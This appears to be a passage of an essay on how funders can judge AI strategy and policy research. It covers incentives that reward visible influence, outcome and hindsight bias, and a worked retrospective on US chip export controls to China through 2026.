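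A comparison of 85 high-scoring and 90 low-scoring case studies from 2014 suggests what the panels rewarded. Outsiders could identify some of the best and worst cases because all of a university's entries in a subject had received the same grade. Of the high-scoring cases, 84% showed that particular groups had benefited, compared with 32% of the low-scoring ones. That is a good reason for a high grade, but the high-scoring cases also tended to simplify how research had led to impact and to express less uncertainty than academic writing usually does. AI strategy researchers who learned to write this way for their funders might do the same in their reports, whose quality depends partly on stating uncertainty honestly.

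### Think tank rankings and claims of influence

Think tanks don't take part in the REF, but their funders increasingly ask for proof of impact. Think tank staff told Bressan and Hoxtell that large foundations and public funders had introduced ideas such as "return on investment" and "value for money" into their decisions. Some thought this had made their organisations more effective, but many complained that it led them to prioritise what was easy to count, such as publications and website visits. None of the interviewees claimed to have a measurement system that was useful in all cases, and only one think tank had ever paid for an outside evaluation.

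The best-known ranking was the University of Pennsylvania's Global Go To Think Tank Index, which asked people around the world to rank think tanks against a list of criteria. Bressan and Hoxtell note that many scholars and practitioners consider its method subjective and unreliable. Few voters could have read much of the think tanks' work, so they probably relied on reputation. A high rank would then improve a think tank's reputation before the next vote. A think tank could also improve its rank by encouraging its friends to vote.

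Self-reported influence is no better. In the 2025 survey by On Think Tanks, 70% of think tanks claimed direct influence. Suppose 30% of think tanks had really changed a policy, and all of them were among those that claimed influence. The other 40% of think tanks would have made a false claim, perhaps sincerely, and a claim of influence would raise the probability that a think tank had changed a policy only from 30% to 43%.

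ODI's chief executive, Sara Pantuliano, told a conference in 2025 that the organisation had moved away from a donor-driven model that rewarded the volume of output over its substance. ODI turned down large contracts that did not fit its mission, closed whole programmes and cut its annual publications by more than half. We have only her account, and ODI was also in financial trouble at the time. Still, an organisation rarely gains much by admitting that it used to publish too much.

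### The incentive in AI policy

AI policy organisations face a similar incentive. In its 2025 letter, IAPS lists its achievements and then asks for donations, but the letter doesn't show how much these achievements matter to donors, or whether IAPS chose its projects with donors in mind. Better evidence of distortion would be an internal plan showing that an organisation dropped an important question because no legislator was interested, or a rise in overstated findings after a funder began to ask for impact figures.

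To learn whether a funder rewards rigour or visible influence, outsiders could grade the rigour of past applicants' work without knowing what the funder decided, then check which of the two better predicted the grants it renewed. This would be more reliable than asking funders what they look for, because an officer may sincerely value rigour and still mostly renew grants to organisations with famous successes.

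The quality of AI strategy research is especially hard to measure, so the multitask model implies that funders should reward influence less here than in most fields. The field also has few funders, and an organisation that loses one may struggle to replace it, so even a mild preference for visible results could affect what people study. For example, if funders counted the bills that research had influenced, researchers would have a reason to work on this year's legislation instead of a problem that might arise in ten years. The problem is smaller when a funder's staff read drafts closely, because they can judge some of the rigour directly. These are predictions from the incentive, not findings about any particular organisation.

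### Possible remedies

The experience of British universities suggests that rewarding influence can encourage useful contact with policymakers, and without a reward some researchers would write reports that no official could use. A funder could still stop rewarding influence, which is sometimes the best choice in the multitask model, but the following remedies would keep some attention on influence and limit the damage from rewarding it.

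Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank that works on electricity in poor countries, says it proposed ending a US government lender's ban on nuclear projects, and it credits Third Way, ClearPath and other allies with helping to push the change through. Sharing credit like this takes almost no effort and would make it easier to spot when several AI policy organisations are claiming the same success. Organisations could game the practice by crediting allies who will return the favour.

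Failures are harder to collect, and the impact stories that the Hub describes are all successes. Bressan and Hoxtell point out that people discuss mistakes openly when they don't fear the consequences, whereas funders often want reports so they can hold somebody accountable. A grantee that has to list its failures can choose harmless ones, such as a badly attended event. The officer could ask for each report's main forecasts and recommendations at publication and review them with the grantee three years later. This would make embarrassing mistakes harder to leave out, but it might encourage vaguer forecasts.

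Outside evaluation of a random sample of reports prevents grantees from submitting only their best cases. Suppose a foundation has paid for 40 reports, ten of which came with badly exaggerated claims of influence. A random sample of five would have a 78% chance of including at least one of the ten. Each evaluation would take weeks of interviews and document review, and cost is probably why so few think tanks have tried it. A grantee that hires its own evaluator can choose a friendly one, so the foundation should choose. Even then, an evaluator who hopes for more work may be reluctant to conclude that the foundation wasted its money.

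For the maternal health articles, the median time from publication to a policy citation was 183 weeks, or about three and a half years. A researcher who needs citations to renew a two-year grant will therefore be tempted to choose a subject officials already care about. A five-year grant would reduce that pressure, but the foundation would have to keep paying an organisation even if its work deteriorated, and would have less money for new ones. Grantees might also relax for three years and then rush out briefings before the renewal. The officer could discourage this by reading one randomly chosen report from each year.

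The UK's Research Excellence Framework combines its grades for papers and impact, so a department can make up for weak papers with impressive impact case studies. A funder could instead score rigour and influence separately, and ignore a report's influence unless the report had first passed a review of its rigour. Each review would take a specialist's time, and reviewers who belong to the same network as the authors might miss a shared mistake. Researchers could also improve their rigour scores by choosing safe questions or adding caveats that don't affect their conclusions.

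Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests giving easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A think tank could pay its communications staff partly by results and its researchers a fixed salary. The communications staff would then have a reason to exaggerate the findings, so the researchers should be able to veto press releases.

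## Judging adopted ideas after the event

A foundation officer who reviews a report three years after publication will often know what happened when somebody followed its advice. This helps her judge whether the advice was correct, but it can distort her view of how well the researchers did their work, because luck sometimes gives governments bad results from careful advice or good results from careless advice.

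Outcome bias means judging a decision or advice by how things turned out instead of by what people knew at the time. Hindsight bias means misremembering or misjudging how likely the outcome seemed beforehand, which leads a reviewer to think the adviser should have seen a failure coming. A reviewer who accepts that the failure looked unlikely may still show outcome bias by thinking less of the adviser because of it.

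### Experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, they rated the decisions 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

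Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Participants may have suspected that the physician knew details missing from the description, so another experiment used bets decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 when the bet won and −6.5 when it lost. They also took account of the prize that the person had turned down, rating the choice of the certain $200 at 15.1 if the bet would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won.

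The last experiment is the closest to a funder's decision about whether to keep supporting an adviser. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the known one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Participants trusted the student more after two wins than after two losses, even though switching made sense only in the second case. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

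Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom read about only one outcome. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This difference is larger than in the original, perhaps because nobody could repeat a rating they remembered from the other version. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they also rated the decision higher after a success.

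The replication had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. It also used a single medical case, and none of these participants were judging policy research. Specialists might do better, but the officer has little reason to assume that knowing the outcome wouldn't affect their judgment or hers.

### Hindsight bias

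The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic demonstration of hindsight bias in 1975. *Hindsight bias*, an online essay, describes an experiment of this type in which five groups of students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. The researchers told four of the groups how the conflict had ended, giving each a different ending. According to Baron and Hershey, people in Fischhoff's study who knew the supposed outcome overestimated how likely it would have seemed to people who didn't.

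Recent attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found the bias. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's replication database, lists that success alongside two failures, including a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, who concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. Hundreds of other studies have examined hindsight bias, some with quite different methods, so it is probably real, but its size in any particular review is uncertain.

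Advisers can suffer badly when a court reasons this way. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) gives the example of an Italian court that sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for not warning the public about an earthquake that killed about 300 people. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014. The prosecutors' other accusation, that the group had reassured residents too much, was fairer because a court could compare what the group said with what seismologists knew before the earthquake.

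### When an outcome is fair evidence

Outcomes still deserve some weight. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is evidence about a decision when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had. Suppose a researcher bases a forecast on confidential interviews that the officer can't read. If the forecast turns out wrong, that is some evidence that the interviews were weaker than the researcher claimed. Outcomes are especially useful when the people under review have a reason to exaggerate how much they knew, as researchers who want another grant do.

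One outcome should usually change the officer's opinion of the research only moderately. Suppose a report gave a policy a 70% chance of working, and she thinks it equally likely that this figure was right or that the researchers were overconfident and the true chance was 40%. The probability she assigns to the 70% figure being right should then rise from 50% to about 64% if the policy works, or fall to about 33% if it fails.

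| Outcome | Chance if the report was right | Chance if it was overconfident | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate that it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy works | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 64% |
| Policy fails | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 33% |

A failure lowers her estimate from 50% to 33%, so she should doubt the report more but not dismiss it. If she already knew that the 70% was right, as the participants knew the odds of the roulette wheel, the failure should not change her opinion.

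A longer record is much more informative. If the same researchers had given ten unrelated policies a 70% chance each, her confidence that their figures were right would fall to 13% if only four had worked and rise to 86% if seven had. Few AI strategy researchers have published ten forecasts that anybody can score, which is a good reason to ask them for more.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

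These calculations assume that the advice didn't affect the outcome, but people adopt advice in order to affect it. If researchers warn of an accident and officials prevent it, the warning can look false. Suppose researchers estimate a 60% chance of a serious AI accident within five years without new safeguards, and a 10% chance with them. The officer thinks it equally likely that these estimates are right or that the researchers exaggerated and the true figures are 10% and 2%. Five years then pass without an accident.

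| What officials did | Chance of no accident if the warning was right | Chance if it was exaggerated | Her estimate that it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the safeguards | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| Ignored the warning | 40% | 90% | 31% |

Five years without an accident are fairly strong evidence against the warning if officials ignored it, but almost no evidence against it if they acted on it. A critic who says "they told us there would be an accident and there wasn't" is treating a warning that officials acted on as if they had ignored it.

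Researchers can also abuse this argument by claiming credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. The best check is to look at places that didn't take the advice. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits might fail in 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. However, those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired. This comparison was possible only because some countries made fewer repairs than others.

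### Ideas that nobody tried

Ideas that governments ignore can't visibly fail. Suppose two think tanks each make 20 proposals, and a quarter of each one's proposals would fail if adopted. Governments adopt 12 from the first think tank and none from the second. The first will have about three public failures and the second will have none, so a reviewer who counted failures would favour the second, even though the two gave equally good advice.

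Participants in the roulette experiment learned what the other bet would have paid, but governments rarely find out what would have happened under the proposal they rejected. Its supporters can therefore keep imagining that it would have worked perfectly, while budgets, lawsuits and badly written rules dilute the adopted proposal. The officer should compare the adopted proposal's results with those the alternative would probably have produced after similar dilution.

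### DeepSeek and the chip controls

The US controls on AI chips, which followed research from CSET and others, show how hard it can be to interpret a policy's outcome. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 used 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research.

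Critics of the controls took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that the controls had failed, since China had produced an excellent model anyway and a shortage of chips may even have forced DeepSeek to become more efficient. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had used H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to stay within the limits of the October 2022 rule and could legally sell to China until the US government tightened the rule a year later. They also pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, so this is fairly good evidence that the controls were having an effect.

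R1 disproves the claim that the controls would stop Chinese companies from making strong models. It doesn't show whether those companies would have made better models, or more of them, with unlimited chips. Suppose the officer thinks that a model like R1 had a 60% chance of appearing by early 2025 if the controls were slowing China down, and an 80% chance if they were useless. If she initially saw a 50% chance that the controls were slowing China down, R1 would lower her estimate only to 43%. The H800 is better evidence that the first rule was flawed, because officials had set a limit that Nvidia could design around within weeks.

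### Chip sales to China up to December 2026

The policy has changed so often since then that "the controls" no longer refers to a single set of rules. After the stricter rule of October 2023 ended sales of the H800, Nvidia made a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration restricted the H20 too in April 2025, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Nvidian Kiinan markkinaosuus romahti 95 prosentista nollaan* (2025). In August the administration agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*.

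By then the Chinese government was also discouraging purchases. It reportedly told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and customs officers began large-scale inspections at major ports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia’s China AI GPU market share has plummeted*, 2025).

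In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. In January the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which the company still could not sell to China. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

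Approvals turned out to be a poor guide to deliveries. The Commerce Department approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that exporters sought permission to send to China, or 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. Their entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, a department official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China.

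The first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences the Chinese government granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says that Nvidia gave no reason, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

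Two days after Nvidia announced the halt, the United States tightened a different part of the policy. It now requires licences for chip sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers might pass the chips on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the same rule, exporters also need a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chips inside China were therefore never a complete measure of what Chinese companies could use.

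In December a congressional committee reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had contributed to Nvidia's comments on the conditions for H200 sales. According to the Straits Times article *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, it was unclear whether officials had adopted any of the suggested changes. If they had, and the conditions later failed, that would be weak evidence against the researchers who first proposed chip controls.

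### What these sales show about the controls

Huang repeatedly called the controls a failure. According to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*, he argued that they had pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers and led the government to invest aggressively in China's chip industry. He had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but he also knew the market well.

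Nvidia's loss of market share is not good evidence for his conclusion, because a ban that worked perfectly would also have reduced its share to zero. The growth of Chinese suppliers is more relevant. By October 2025 the Chinese chip designer Cambricon had reached about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. This was real progress, but Cambricon was still at least five years behind. China was also already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls, so the controls can explain only part of its progress.

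China's reluctance to import the H200 is harder to interpret. It counts against Huang's argument that American sales would keep China from developing its own chips, since the Chinese government restricted imports partly to protect domestic suppliers. Huang could answer that China had already learned from the controls not to depend on the United States. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. Supporters of the controls also can't attribute the whole shortage of American chips in China in 2026 to the controls, because the Chinese government was keeping many of the chips out.

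The export controls probably made advanced computing more expensive and harder to get for Chinese companies, especially before the H200 decision. Those companies still built strong models, and the controls probably encouraged investment in Chinese chips. It remains unclear whether delaying Chinese companies was worth encouraging that investment.

### Which predictions anyone can score

To judge the research fairly, the officer needs to know what people said would happen. Most public statements from before the October 2022 rule are aims or arguments, not forecasts with dates and probabilities.

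| Date | Prediction or aim | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Khan and Flynn: controls on equipment would keep China dependent on imported advanced chips | Partly, but it has no deadline |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI: stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips | Yes, though it is an aim |
| September 2022 | Sullivan: keep "as large of a lead as possible" | No |
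| May 2023 | Huang: if China can't buy American chips, it will build its own | Partly, but it has no deadline |
| January 2025 | Amodei: if China can't get millions of chips, only the US and its allies may have the most powerful AI in 2026–27, at least for a while | Only if the condition holds |

The commission's aim is the easiest to judge. In late 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips. China's SMIC had not fully matched the 5-nanometre chips that TSMC had introduced in 2020, two generations earlier. The lead was therefore large enough to meet the aim, although it belonged to a Taiwanese company. It also owed a lot to the Dutch government, which had been refusing to let China buy the most advanced chipmaking machines since before October 2022.

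Khan and Flynn's prediction has been fairly accurate so far. The applications to export 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies still wanted foreign chips six years later. The H200 policy is closer to their proposal than the October 2022 rule was, because it lets China buy some advanced chips. But Khan and Flynn also wanted to refuse chips to dangerous users, and according to the House committee, the approved buyers include companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

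Huang's prediction is coming true to some extent, but most of his opponents also expected China to try to build its own chips, so this doesn't favor his view over theirs. The two sides disagreed about how quickly China could succeed, and Huang gave no date. It is too early to judge Amodei's prediction, and the condition it depended on may no longer hold now that the government has approved H200 sales.

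### A procedure for a fair retrospective

Knowing about outcome bias is not enough to avoid it, as Baron and Hershey's students showed. Baron and Hershey suggest re-analysing bad outcomes from the position of the person who had to decide. Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) gives its staff similar advice about case reviews. For AI strategy research, the officer could organise a retrospective in five steps:

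1. **Fix the date.** She chooses the last day on which the researchers could have changed their advice, usually the day of publication. For Khan and Flynn's paper this is in April 2020, so the judges should not expect it to anticipate ChatGPT.
2. **Recover the evidence available then.** An assistant collects what the researchers could have read, including evidence against their view. The assistant should use archived copies, because researchers revise papers after governments act on them.
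3. **List the stated predictions and conditions.** The assistant copies these in the original words, with any dates and probabilities. If a report said that controls would work only with Dutch and Japanese cooperation, that condition belongs on the list.
4. **Have judges rate the reasoning before they learn the outcome.** The judges receive the report and the evidence without the researchers' names, mixed with ignored reports from the same year. They also write down how likely each possible outcome would be if the reasoning was sound, and how likely if it wasn't.
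5. **Add the outcome.** The officer uses the judges' own figures to update their ratings, as in the example of the policy with a 70% chance. She keeps the original ratings too, so that anybody can see how much the outcome changed them.

The fourth step is difficult for famous cases, since anyone qualified to judge a paper on chip controls already knows about DeepSeek. The officer could give specialists individual claims without saying where they came from, such as Khan's evidence about how long China would need to build its own chipmaking machines. She could also look for reviews written before October 2022. Outcome bias can't have affected these, though their writers may have had other biases.

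For less famous reports, an evaluator can measure hindsight bias directly by telling only half the judges the outcome and comparing the two groups' ratings. If the informed judges rate a failed proposal one point lower on a seven-point scale, much of the criticism comes from knowing the result. For new reports, the simplest solution is to ask two or three specialists for ratings at publication, before anyone can know the outcome, and keep those ratings on file until the review.
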